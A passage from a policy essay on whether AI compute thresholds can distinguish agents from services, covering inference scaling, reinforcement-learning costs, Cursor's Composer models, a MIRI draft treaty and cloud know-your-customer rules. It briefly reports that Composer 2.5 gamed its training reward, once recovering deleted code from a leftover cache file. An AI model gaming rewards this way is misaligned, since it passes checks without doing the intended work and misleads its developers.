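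A user can also save the extra inference for the few tasks that justify it. The shop's owner might pay for 1,000 times the normal amount when the agent negotiates a yearly supply contract, but for nothing extra when it answers a question about delivery times. Ord points out that adding inference to the legal count would be awkward because the total would then depend on how each customer used the model. He briefly suggests a lower threshold for models trained to benefit from heavy inference.

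Caparelli Piochi agrees with Ord in *The Inference Gap* and cites DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. R1 is a good example of a strong model below the European threshold, but its developers had trained it to reason at length, so inference alone doesn't explain the result. Caparelli Piochi also notes that one agent task can involve hundreds of model calls, and that total inference compute can far exceed training compute. But at 100 million tokens a month each, about 300,000 shop agents would have to run for a month to use as much compute as training their model did.

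Ord acknowledges an important weakness in his argument. Many methods of using more inference stop improving results beyond a certain amount of compute. He expected developers to keep raising these limits, and noted that OpenAI had demonstrated o3 with 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model used.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) checks the argument against public benchmark results. The research was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and so has a stake in whether thresholds work. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by estimated training compute and by the number of tokens they used on each benchmark, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

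The main estimate is that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute, or 1.4 orders of magnitude more, to perform equally well. It is based on how many tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. That is a 14-fold difference, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude rather than 1.4. Both numbers fit an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson of one to two orders. Counting tokens may also overstate the extra inference compute, since a model with less training compute often has fewer weights and uses fewer FLOP per token.

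This is almost exactly Ord's rate. If 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute replace one of training compute, each order of magnitude of inference compute is worth 1 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.7, orders of magnitude of training compute. Ord and Ruiloba Portilla therefore agree on the rate but disagree about how far inference compute can substitute for training compute.

The benchmark data support Ruiloba Portilla on that question. For models from every half-year release period, additional tokens raised scores by less and less, until the scores stopped rising. Models with more training compute also scored higher at every token budget. Some of that lead could come from better methods, because the models with the most training compute also tend to be newer. Comparing gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b avoids this problem, since OpenAI released both on the same day. The larger model took nine times as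 much training compute and scored higher at every token budget. It also gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, although the smaller model gained more per token on tau2-bench, which tests tool use.

The data are limited, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges. Developers of closed models seldom publish their training compute, so many of the figures are estimates, and most of the benchmarks cover science and mathematics. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, in which a model makes many attempts and a separate process picks the best. A coding agent can do this well because it can run tests on each attempt. The number of tokens that models can use before their performance plateaus has also generally grown. A jump from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ through inference alone looks unlikely on this evidence, but a jump of one order of magnitude,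 the distance between the European and Californian thresholds, looks quite feasible.

Both services and agents can use extra inference. The translation firm could have its model draft each clause ten times and choose the best version, which might match the quality of a model with more training. So inference scaling makes training compute a less accurate guide to any system's capability, whereas a scaffold changes what kind of system it is. A strict cap on training would still limit how well an agent could run the shop, even if the owner paid for a lot of inference. But the owner could still put a weaker model in the same loop, with the same access to the bank account, and it would run the shop, though badly.

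## Making an agent by reinforcement learning on an existing model

An agent can only be as good as its model allows, whatever software surrounds it. A developer who wants a better agent can train the model further on the kind of work the agent will do, which adds to the compute that an authority counts. The amount varies enormously. Researchers at Princeton and UC Davis improved a small coding agent in three days with four chips. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, reportedly used several times as much compute to adapt a model as the original developer had used to create it.

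### Rollouts, rewards and updates

Reinforcement learning can train a model on a long task without the example of every step that supervised fine-tuning would need. It requires only the task and a way of scoring the result, and the model can practise in a simulated environment, where mistakes do no harm.

For the online shop, the environment might consist of a fake inbox, a fake bank and a list of invented orders, and one of the tasks might be the complaint about the broken lamp. A round of training has four steps:

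1. The scaffold gives the model the task and runs the usual loop of tool requests and results until the model stops. The record of this attempt is a rollout.
2. The model attempts the same task several more times. It picks each token partly at random, so the rollouts differ.
3. A program scores each rollout, for instance with 1 if the right customer got the right refund and 0 otherwise.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that what the model wrote in the better rollouts becomes more likely, and what it wrote in the worse ones less likely.

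The slightly changed model then goes on to other tasks, usually for thousands of rounds.

One common algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 for a model that solves mathematics problems. It compares each rollout with the others on the same task. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

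Suppose the model tries the lamp complaint four times and succeeds once. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the order, refunds $30, replies | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Refunds the wrong customer | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Apologises but sends no money | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Gives up after an error from the bank | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

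The algorithm scales its update by the advantage, so it pushes the model three times as hard towards the successful rollout as away from each failure. With two successes and two failures, the advantages would be 1 and −1. If all four rollouts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore works only on tasks that the model already gets right some of the time.

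Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences in reward. If all four rollouts send the correct refund, but one scores 0.99 instead of 1 because of a clumsy reply, its advantage is −1.73, the same as if it had failed while the others succeeded. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, gives this as a reason for leaving out the division.

Programming suits reinforcement learning because automatic tests can score the results. In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents inside mini-swe-agent, the small scaffold that also runs on unmodified models. Each task had eight rollouts of up to 35 turns, and a rollout was rewarded only if the repaired program passed every test.

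Some training for tool use needs no working environment. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used a reward that checks whether the model has named the right tool and filled in the right details. They trained a model with three billion weights on about 3,900 examples, which included misspelled requests and misleading tool descriptions. The model also coped better with timeouts and login errors than an earlier model trained on clean examples, although its training had contained neither. A shop agent would need the same skill when the bank's server is down.

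### What small runs cost

Researchers often measure a training run in GPU-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. Xu and colleagues used four Nvidia H200 chips for about 72 hours, or 288 GPU-hours, to train an agent with eight billion weights. Denain and Wu (2026) assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour for a similar chip in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an article for the research group Epoch AI. At that price, the run would cost about $430 to $860.

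The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, rose modestly, from 26.6% to 30.2%. Ordinary GRPO raised it to 28.0%, and an added exercise in telling apart two similar records of past work produced the rest of the gain. The starting model, Klear-AgentForge-8B, was already fine-tuned as a coding agent. Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model of the same size, rose only from 5.0% to 7.0% with the same training. Klear-AgentForge's earlier fine-tuning probably contributed far more to its ability than the 288 GPU-hours did.

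The arithmetic of GRPO may explain part of the difference. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in eight rollouts is about 34%, so two thirds of the groups contribute nothing. At a success rate of 26.6%, about 92% of the groups contain a success. (This assumes that the training tasks are as hard as the benchmark, and all equally hard, which is surely not quite true.)

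Zheng, Chambon and colleagues at Meta's research lab FAIR trained a model with 32 billion weights to write and run Python code while solving programming-contest problems (*Correctness vs Efficiency*, 2026). Each run used 256 H100 chips for about 18 hours, or 4,608 GPU-hours, with 16 rollouts per problem and at most six tool calls per rollout.

That figure excludes the preparation. The starting model did not reliably use the Python tool that contest problems require, so the researchers first ran two rounds of reinforcement learning with partial credit for using the right tools. After each round, they went back to the original model and fine-tuned it on the successful rollouts. This preparation took another 9,728 GPU-hours, about twice as many as the final run.

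Zheng and colleagues wanted to compare rewards, so their results are better evidence of how the training changed the model's behaviour than of how much the model improved. They ran the final stage six times, with tests that ranged from lenient to strict about slow programs. In the tool-use runs, 140 submitted programs ran out of time or memory after the most lenient training, and 89 did after the strictest. The share of hard problems solved barely changed, because the stricter training led to more wrong answers.

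Multiplying GPU-hours by 3,600 seconds per hour and by the chip's useful operations per second gives the total FLOP. An H100 or H200 has a top speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, and 4 × 10¹⁴ is a reasonable estimate for a chip in efficient use. For the eight-billion-weight agent, 288 GPU-hours × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ is about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Training run | GPU-hours | FLOP, at 4 × 10¹⁴ per second |
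|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 8B coding agent | 288 | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Zheng and colleagues, 32B agent with a computer terminal | 4,096 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Zheng and colleagues, 32B tool use, final run | 4,608 | 7 × 10²¹ |
| Zheng and colleagues, 32B tool use with bootstrapping | 14,336 | 2 × 10²² |
| Zheng and colleagues, 32B single-answer reasoning | 11,264 | 1.6 × 10²² |

These numbers are probably too high. Chips spend much of a reinforcement-learning run generating rollouts, which uses them less efficiently than ordinary training does. Denain and Wu assume that such runs reach 5 to 20% of the chips' top speed, and their appendix uses a lower range. At 5 to 20%, the small agent took between 5 × 10¹⁹ and 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the final tool-use run took between 8 × 10²⁰ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

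Even the higher numbers are far below the European thresholds of 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The legal total also includes the base model's training, so a run matters only for how much it adds to that total. If compute scales with model size, the whole tool-use sequence would take three times as much on the 100-billion-weight successor model, or about 6 × 10²² FLOP. That is 0.5% of the successor's 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the figure in the European notification would stay the same.

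The published costs also leave out failed experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. A company that copies a published training recipe can skip many of the failed attempts that the recipe's inventor had to pay for.

### Cursor's Composer

Cursor is the main public example of a company that spent far more. Its programming tool includes an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the tool has been called Grok Build since November 2026. For Composer 2, the model it released for this agent in March 2026, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

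Cursor trained the model in two phases. In the first, continued pretraining, the model continued learning to predict the next token, mostly in computer code. The second was reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools as customers' agents. The reward depended mainly on whether the code worked, with smaller adjustments for things like style and unfinished to-do lists. The model also learned to summarise its own history when a task outgrew its context window. Each rollout's final reward applied to these summaries too, so training favoured those that kept what the agent needed later.

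The results were much better than those of the small runs. On CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor engineers' work, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it rose from 65.1% to 73.7% in Cursor's software, but Moonshot had reported 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 in its own software. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fitting the model to Cursor's tools.

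Composer 2.5 followed in May, with the same base model and 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the company made some of them. An agent removes a feature from a working program, the model has to rebuild it, and the program's existing tests provide the reward. The model sometimes earned the reward without doing the work as intended, once by recovering deleted code from a cache file that the task's designers had left behind. On a harder version of CursorBench, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2%, against 52.2% for Composer 2.

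Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) and VentureBeat. The technical report describes the training in detail but does not give this split. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's product page, *Composer*, states that 85% of the compute went into "additional training and RL".

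Both shares include the continued pretraining on code, so neither measures reinforcement learning alone. Moonshot's statement on Composer 2, which Willison (2026) reposted, also mentions both phases. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, which announced an earlier model, comes closer to isolating reinforcement learning. It reports that the company scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same base, and that post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining.

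If Kimi K2.5 took one unit of compute to train, Composer 2 took four in total and Composer 2.5 took about 6.7. Both Composer models are built on Kimi K2.5, so Cursor's own part would have grown from three units to about 5.7 between March and May.

Cursor has not stated these shares in FLOP. *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute*, a social media post by elie (2026), roughly equates Composer 2.5's budget with training a model that uses 200 billion weights per token on 56 trillion tokens. The usual formula puts that at 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than six times the European threshold for systemic risk but below the Californian one. The post is thin evidence, and the true figure could easily be a few times higher or lower. Training on this scale might also make Cursor a new provider under the EU's rule for companies that heavily retrain someone else's model.

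### An exception to the threshold argument?

Composer is an exception to the premise that an agent needs little extra training. Suppose every agent developer further trains its base model, using k times the compute that the base model originally took, and services use base models unchanged. One threshold on total training compute can then separate all the agents from all the services if the largest base model took less than (1 + k) times the compute of the smallest.

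For the tool-use runs, k is only about 0.005. For Composer 2.5, it is about 5.7 if all of Cursor's training counts as agent training. If k were 5.7 for the two companies in the earlier example, whose base models took 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, any threshold from 2 × 10²⁵ up to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would catch both agents and neither service.

That result depends on companies behaving in ways they mostly do not. An agent made with only a scaffold would stay under the threshold, and a translation firm would exceed it if it switched to a heavily trained model because that model was better or cheaper. Base models also differ in training compute by much more than a factor of 6.7, even among those that European law covers.

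Not all of Cursor's extra compute went into making the model an agent. Some went into continued pretraining on code, which would also help a service that finishes the line a programmer is typing. To test how this pretraining affected the agent, Cursor gave copies of a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of it, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The models that had become better at predicting code later earned higher rewards.

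Composer is also a specialist in programming, though it can work through hundreds of tool calls. A general agent that could run a shop might need as much training in many other fields, or much less if the habits it learned in programming carried over. Xu and colleagues found some transfer, since their coding agents also got better at answering questions about long documents, but that task is very different from running a business.

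### The growth of reinforcement learning

Pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute when legislators were drafting the EU's AI Act, according to a 2025 article by Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind. Reasoning training, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning to make models better at working through problems, was still small. OpenAI had not published the figures for o1, but the article estimated that its reasoning training probably used less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. But reasoning-training compute was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and the article warned that it could soon make up most of the total.

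Growth that fast has to end once reinforcement learning stops being a small part of the compute budget. If it uses 0.1 units of compute for every unit of pre-training, a tenfold increase takes the total from 1.1 units to 2, which a rich company can easily afford. The next tenfold increase takes the total to 11. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as companies can buy or rent chips.

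Evidence from 2026 suggests that the leading developers have made much of this shift, although it doesn't include their shares. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote in January that major gains in ability were coming from more reinforcement-learning compute and that the laboratories were concentrating on scaling it. With Composer, one company has passed the halfway point, if continued pretraining counts.

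Poor returns could still hold the growth back. Ord has also argued, based on OpenAI's published charts, that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times more inference. If so, companies might prefer to let their agents think for longer rather than train them more. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that training methods have probably improved since. It also notes that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference.

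Researchers disagree about how much new ability reinforcement learning creates. Several papers argue that it mostly makes a model more consistent at tasks it could already do occasionally. If so, the model's average score should rise while its best result out of many attempts stays about the same. Cursor found that both rose during Composer 2's training. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush takes this as a sign that the model was learning new solutions. If that holds more widely, developers have a strong reason to keep spending on agent training.

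Once one developer has done this training, though, others can copy the result with much less compute. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned their original model on successful rollouts, each round took about 256 GPU-hours, an eighteenth of the GPU-hours used for the reinforcement learning that had produced the rollouts. A competitor can collect similar records from another company's finished agent. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic has said MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in this way. So even if agent training at the leading companies becomes enormous, runs too small to reach any compute threshold will probably remain a practical way to make a fairly good agent.

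### Large runs are visible, but their purpose is not

An authority has a better chance of noticing a run the size of Composer's, because the run needs many chips and the developer would have to report it if the total compute crossed a threshold. But Cursor's main training job used GPUs in three regions, and separate clusters in the United States and Europe generated the rollouts, so a cloud company that rented out one of these clusters might see only a fraction of the total.

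A model's total training compute can also keep rising after release. Cursor describes "real-time RL" that uses customers' reactions as the reward and can produce an improved version of Composer several times a day. If a law counts later training, as California's does, the developer of such a model may cross a threshold long after launch.

An authority would not learn much about the resulting agent by testing the base model. When Cursor was choosing between Kimi K2.5 and two other open-weight models, it ignored their scores as coding agents because those abilities can change drastically during reinforcement learning. It looked instead at each model's knowledge of programming, its ability to keep track of edits, and how well it predicted code.

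The next Cursor model will be even harder to divide into a base and an agent. In May, the company announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. In July, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). When the same companies carry out every stage of training, outsiders cannot calculate the compute used in the later stages by subtracting a published base model's compute from the total.

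A developer that reported its reinforcement learning compute separately would still not reveal whether it was building an agent. In the Meta experiments, Zheng and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-weight model in two ways, using the same contest problems and the same kind of reward. One version reasoned and then gave a single answer, like a bounded service. The other worked in a computer terminal for up to 72 turns, running commands and reading the results. Training took about 44 hours on 256 chips for the single-answer version and about 16 for the terminal agent, partly because the single-answer version trained for twice as many steps. A threshold of 10²² FLOP on reinforcement learning would have covered the single-answer model but not the agent.

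## Proposals to repair compute thresholds

Regulators and researchers have proposed more careful changes than a separate threshold for reinforcement learning. Most would change what an authority counts or where it sets the threshold. The most radical would replace the compute count with tests of the model.

### Firms that retrain someone else's model

The EU already uses a relative threshold for modified models. Under its guidelines, a firm that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission chose a relative threshold because the same change takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. A firm that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead: a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic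 risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it does not.

By the figure eWeek reported, Cursor's own training of Composer 2 used about three times as much compute as training the base model did, or nine times the limit. Xu and colleagues trained their coding agent in 288 GPU-hours, using at most about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and even the lower of the two fixed limits is about 80 times higher than that.

The rule does cover models made by modifying another developer's model. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified one automatically has it, and the new provider must notify the Commission. If the original model does not have systemic risk, the new provider must still add the original developer's compute to its own. Composer 2 would therefore pass 10²⁵ FLOP if Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

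The new provider must also document its changes, including any new sources of training data. For Composer, this would presumably include describing the simulated programming sessions, and an official who read the file could work out that Cursor had trained an agent, which a FLOP figure alone would not show. But a firm that used as much compute to train a legal translator would have to file the same kind of document, and a firm that made an agent with a scaffold or a small training run would file nothing. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes cases above the threshold as exceptional.

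The rule also depends on who does the training. If Moonshot itself had given Kimi K2.5 the same training, the Commission would have regarded the result as the same model, with a larger compute total and updated documents but no new provider. A company that trains its own model from scratch, as Cursor has begun to do with SpaceXAI, has no original model to measure against.

### A cap with its own limit for post-training

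The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has made a much stricter proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Post-training would have its own limit of 10²³ FLOP, intended for models that already exist when the treaty takes effect.

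Those models are the reason for the extra limit. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them had open weights. Scher and colleagues think that nobody could stop people from using these models, but that governments could stop large modifications. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost around $1 million, so a run at the post-training limit would cost roughly $100,000.

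Few other proposals cover post-training in such detail. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that only MIRI's sets a numerical limit on post-training. The bans in that comparison start at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists a proposed threshold as low as 10²¹. This million-fold range reflects ignorance about how much compute is dangerous. MIRI describes its choice of 10²⁴ as a gamble.

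The post-training limit would allow the 100-billion-weight successor model about 170 billion tokens of further training, by the usual formula. That is enough for the Meta researchers' tool-use training, even when scaled up to the larger model.

| Training run | FLOP added | EU one-third line | MIRI approval line (10²²) | MIRI post-training limit (10²³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 8B coding agent | 4 × 10²⁰ | below | below | below |
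| Zheng and colleagues, 32B terminal agent | 6 × 10²¹ | below | below | below |
| Zheng and colleagues, 32B single-answer model | 1.6 × 10²² | below | above | below |
| Tool-use training scaled to the successor model, as one run | 6 × 10²² | below | above | below |
| Composer 2 | about 3 times its base model | above | above | above |

The treaty would have stopped Composer, but not most of the ways of making an agent with less compute. For runs between the approval line and the prohibition, it would also give officials much better information than a FLOP count. The developer would have to show them all its training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. An inspector who found thousands of fake inboxes and bank accounts in the data would know that the developer was training an agent. Under the draft, inspectors would look for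 unapproved training methods, and officials could pause a run if the model's abilities or behaviour worried them, but neither would have to treat agents differently from services.

The post-training limit is also harder to enforce than the main ban. Owners could keep clusters of up to 16 H100 chips outside the monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so secretly training a large new model would be impractical. But at the same speed, the cluster would reach the post-training limit in about 73 days. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so an illegal agent-training run might take several months, which is still feasible for a patient developer with half a million dollars of hardware.

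None of the three limits would apply to a scaffold. The draft defines a training run as a process that changes a model's parameters, and it expressly excludes prompting from the methods used to create frontier models. If the successor model existed before the treaty, the shop's owner could keep using it, and the treaty would not limit how many bank accounts the owner connected it to. The countries would also promise not to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). That promise might cover a scaffold for automated AI research, but probably not one that sells lamps.

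Scher and colleagues chose not to restrict inference because they want people to keep the benefits of existing models, and because they think it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. They also judged, in August 2025, that existing models did not seem capable enough to advance superintelligence much through inference. That judgement may not last. If the length of tasks that agents can complete has kept doubling every seven months, it has grown almost fivefold since then. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can cause a catastrophe through inference, governments would have to control inference as well, by more invasive means.

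The treaty's exceptions explicitly consider purpose. Its technical body could authorise training for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. This would work for a model trained to do one job, but it wouldn't help the contract translation firm, because an exception for training a general model would also let someone build the shop agent. The exceptions favour narrow systems over general ones, but they don't really separate services from agents, since a self-driving car is both in Drexler's sense.

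### A lower line for models trained to think longer

Ord's suggestion addresses a different weakness, the ability of extra inference to make up for missing training. He would keep a line at 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training for all models and add a second one, perhaps at 10²⁴, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. A model would be covered if it passed either test:

pre-training > 10²⁶ FLOP, or
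pre-training > 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training for heavy inference

The lower threshold would probably cover the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, and gpt-oss-120b, at about 5 × 10²⁴. It would miss gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI also trained to reason, because its training used only about 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

The gap between the two thresholds may be larger than necessary. At Ruiloba Portilla's estimated exchange rate between training and inference compute, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 600 times as much inference as usual to match one trained with 10²⁶, and its performance might well stop improving before then. Setting the lower threshold at 10²⁵ would burden fewer developers and still cover models trained with a tenth of the compute of the upper threshold.

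Ord concedes that his version would be more complicated and have fewer bright lines. Someone would have to decide how much reasoning training is enough. Developers also now use reasoning training for most of their leading models, and if nearly every model above 10²⁴ FLOP meets the extra condition, the rule becomes an ordinary threshold set a hundred times lower.

Still, Ord's rule considers the kind of training a model has had as well as the amount, which is a step towards recording purpose. But long reasoning is useful for proving theorems and interpreting contracts, not only for running a shop. The single-answer model in the Meta experiments had plenty of reasoning training and no tools.

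A legislator could keep Ord's structure and apply the lower threshold to models trained to use tools over many steps. This rule would cover Composer, and might have covered the Meta terminal agent if its base model was large enough. It would usefully identify models that developers had prepared for agent work, but it would not show which customers were running agents.

### Adding inference to the total

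In Europe, some inference already counts toward a model's training compute. When a provider assesses whether its model has systemic risk, the European Commission expects it to include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which is training material written by another model or an earlier version of the same one. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. By the same reasoning, the compute for failed rollouts in reinforcement learning should count too.

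Counting this kind of inference makes sense because it can improve a model permanently. Ord describes a cycle in which a developer uses extra inference to get better answers from a model, then trains the next model to produce those answers directly. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, became very strong in this way by playing against itself. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe whether AI companies now do the same with language models, but found that the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given level of ability had fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, though estimates varied widely. Good synthetic data is therefore getting much cheaper to make.

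The European compute count has gaps, some of them deliberate. Providers need not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download, to train separate models that score the outputs, or to run experiments that only added to the researchers' knowledge. A developer could publish its synthetic data and train on it without counting the compute used to make it, although its competitors could then use the data too.

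Inference after release is a harder case, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that people disagree about whether thresholds should include it. Ord mainly objects that counting customers' inference would regulate dangerous uses, whereas existing thresholds regulate dangerous objects. The amount of inference is also a poor guide to how a model is used, which is a problem even for someone who worries about agents and may therefore want to regulate uses.

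If the law counted all the inference that customers ran on the successor model, the total would equal the model's training compute after 60 trillion tokens, whether those tokens went into shop agents or contracts. A popular translation service would reach that point long before a few hundred agents did. For an open-weight model, nobody could add up the total.

Counting inference per task would not reliably separate agents from services, although the shop agent uses as much inference in a month as 5,000 contract translations. The agent's task has no end, so the law would have to say where one task stops and the next begins. The owner could restart the agent every morning, which would reduce each "task" to the equivalent of about 170 translations. A mathematics service that spent 100 million tokens on a single proof would use as much inference as the agent does in a month, even though it would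 stop when it finished the proof.

Combining training and inference into one figure can even put the translation firm above a threshold and the shop agent below it. By Ord's rule of thumb, the successor model needs about 21 times its usual inference to perform like a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. If the translation firm had the model draft each clause 21 times and pick the best version, it would cross an effective-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The shop agent would stay below that threshold if it used the usual amount of inference for each step.

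More precise accounting of compute would not distinguish agent building from service building. Suppose two developers start from the same base model and use the same number of tokens for reinforcement learning. One trains on simulated shops and the other on contracts that lawyers have scored, and their customers later use equal amounts of inference. An authority with perfect records of every operation would have identical figures for both, so any rule based only on those figures would treat them alike, however many thresholds it set or however it weighted the figures. The developers differ in the content of their training data and in the tools their customers connect to the model.

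### Testing abilities instead of counting compute

Tests can detect differences that compute figures don't show. An evaluator could put a model in a loop, give it a simulated shop with a bank account, and see how long it keeps the shop in business. MIRI would ideally base its limits on abilities too, but it objects that a dangerous model might be impossible to contain by the time anyone could test it.

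European law already lets the European Commission designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. This could cover a small model that had learned from a much larger one. But the Commission expects the standard to rise as the best models improve, so a model good enough to run a business unattended could fall short of it once newer models were better.

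A fixed test of agent work would avoid that problem and would probably narrow the gap more than any other repair. It could cover a capable agent model that took little compute to train, and would exempt a large model that was very poor at long tasks. It would not distinguish between the two firms, because both rent the same successor model, with the same abilities. If that model passed the shop test, the translation firm would also be renting a model that could run a shop.

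People who defend compute thresholds can reply that a threshold doesn't have to distinguish agents from services by itself. In the scheme Heim and Koessler favour, the threshold only starts the scrutiny, and an evaluation of agentic abilities can follow. Europe roughly follows this order, because passing 10²⁵ FLOP triggers the duty to test the model. MIRI's draft would start the scrutiny earlier, since officials could ask for copies of a model during a monitored run and pause the training. That partly answers the worry that tests come too late.

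This reply is persuasive for large models, and it makes a better case for keeping thresholds than any of the refinements to the compute count. It is weaker for agents built on models below the threshold, because those models may never be evaluated. A good test result can also go out of date, since a new scaffold or further training can change how well a model works as an agent. The European Commission requires providers of systemic-risk models to keep assessing them for as long as they are in use, but a model's developer may not know about a scaffold that a customer recently wrote.

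Even with an accurate test, an authority must decide what to do with a model that passes. It could restrict the model for everyone, which would hurt the translation firm, or let the developer sell it freely and restrict only certain uses, such as unsupervised access to bank accounts. Only the second policy would separate agents from services, and to enforce it, someone has to find out what each customer is doing with the model.

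## Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing

Cloud providers already know whom they bill, so an authority that wants to know how people use a model might start with them. Banks have long had to know their customers, and since 2023 researchers and the US government have proposed similar rules for cloud computing. Most of these proposals concern training rather than inference.

### From banks to data centres

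Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require US banks to verify the identity of each new customer. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who really own or control it. The bank then assesses the risk of money laundering or terrorist financing, looks more closely at riskier customers, keeps monitoring their accounts, and reports suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury.

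*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) applies the know-your-customer model to the training of the most advanced AI systems. A cloud company would record a customer's legal name, registration, directors and owners, and check them against government registers. It would also ask what the computing power was for and whether the customer planned to sublet it. The government would define high-risk profiles, which might include companies under sanctions, companies with unclear funding, and customers who ask for far more compute than today's leading models need. The cloud company would report any customer who matched a profile, and the government could order it to stop serving that customer.

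Egan and Heim wanted the scheme to start at about the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023. Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, so they could use their billing records to work out how close a customer was to the threshold. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50% and 80%. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP and the customer used H100 chips at half their top speed, the customer would reach it after about 56 million chip-hours, with warnings at 28 million and 45 million.

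The cloud bill gives only a rough figure for the compute used to train any one model. It doesn't show how efficiently the chips ran. Egan and Heim also note that a developer's total use, including earlier versions and experiments, could be two to four times the compute of the training run.

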